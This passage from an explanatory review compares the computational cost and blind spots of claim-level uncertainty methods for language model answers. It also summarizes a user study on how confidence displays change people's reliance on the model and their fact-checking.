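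To produce readable text, the model writes a final answer from the claims whose confidence is above a chosen threshold. This moves the matching problem to the end of the process, because the answer could combine two claims or add a causal link that was not on the list. The confidences would then apply to the listed claims but not exactly to the final answer.

### What the methods cost

Sampling takes more computation than reading token probabilities. The table applies Bouchard and colleagues' formulas to an answer with 25 claims in five sentences, with ten samples and six answers to each question. The row for stated confidence assumes one request to split the answer into claims and one for each claim.

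| Method | Additional texts to generate | Comparisons between texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims: support across samples | 11 | 250 |
| Claims: graph | 31 | 750 |
| Claims: questions | 176 | 125 |
| Claims: stated confidence | 26 | 0 |
| Sentences: support across samples | 10 | 50 |
| Sentences: closest sentence | 10 | 250 |
| Sentences: questions | 65 | 50 |

The texts differ in length, since a sample is a complete answer and a reply to a question may be one word. Even so, the question method for claims is a poor choice because it requires generating the most texts and has some of the lowest AUROCs. The graph method needs three times as many comparisons as counting support and gives almost the same result.

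Counting support can also use fewer samples. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC by 0.05–0.07, but going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. With five samples, the counts in the first row of the table fall to 6 texts and 125 comparisons.

The choice of entailment model also affects how much computation is needed. Bouchard and colleagues used a small one, which took about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor to count support for a whole dataset. In *IUQ*, a large language model makes these judgments. For each topic, writing five answers took an average of 1,331 tokens, but checking which claims they supported took about 136,000. The questions, answers and contradiction estimates took another 114,000. IUQ therefore uses about 81% more tokens than the graph method, excluding those used to grade claims for the experiment.

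CURE, by contrast, requires a lot of computation during training, but afterwards the model only has to write its reasoning, the list of claims and the final answer.

### Errors that come from the split

All these methods avoid matching claims to tokens, but they still need a list of claims, and they score whatever is on it. If a splitter drops the year from a negated sentence or the condition from a hypothetical one, the methods will score a claim that the text doesn't make.

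Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. The source supported all but one, though 13 were unclear without context. Only three claims were missing. These results are reassuring for biographies and encyclopedic facts, which contain few conditions or arguments. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes claims can stand alone, and that this may not hold in practice.

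Scoring claims separately also misses errors in how the claims fit together. In the biography that merged two men called Dick Hanley, the swimmer's year of birth and the footballer's year of death would both get high scores if every sample supported them. A widespread misconception would also get a high score if the model repeated it in every sample.

If claims on the list overlap, as the three about Michael Collins's role do, an average score for the whole answer also counts the same information several times.

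### How people use confidence displays

Separate scores should help readers decide what to check, but *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) suggests that more detail doesn't always make people more careful. In its experiment, 192 people without medical jobs answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got four right and four wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

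Each person saw answers with either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or highlighting on uncertain words.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Steps of the argument | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Single words | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change | 64.8% |

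Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often, although agreeing half the time would have been ideal. Scores for each step made people check outside sources less often, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The single score for the whole answer didn't significantly change agreement or checking, but both it and the step scores lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

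None of the displays scored separate factual claims. The closest one scored steps of the argument, but it also included a diagram of how each step supported or opposed the conclusion, which may have persuaded people regardless of the scores. The scores also came from different sources: the model stated its confidence in whole answers and steps, while the word scores came from token probabilities. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of how detailed the scores were.

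The scores were also uncalibrated, which may be why none of the displays significantly improved accuracy. The difficulty of the questions probably also limited the benefit of checking. One participant reported checking the answers carefully and being very confident in them, but got only half right.
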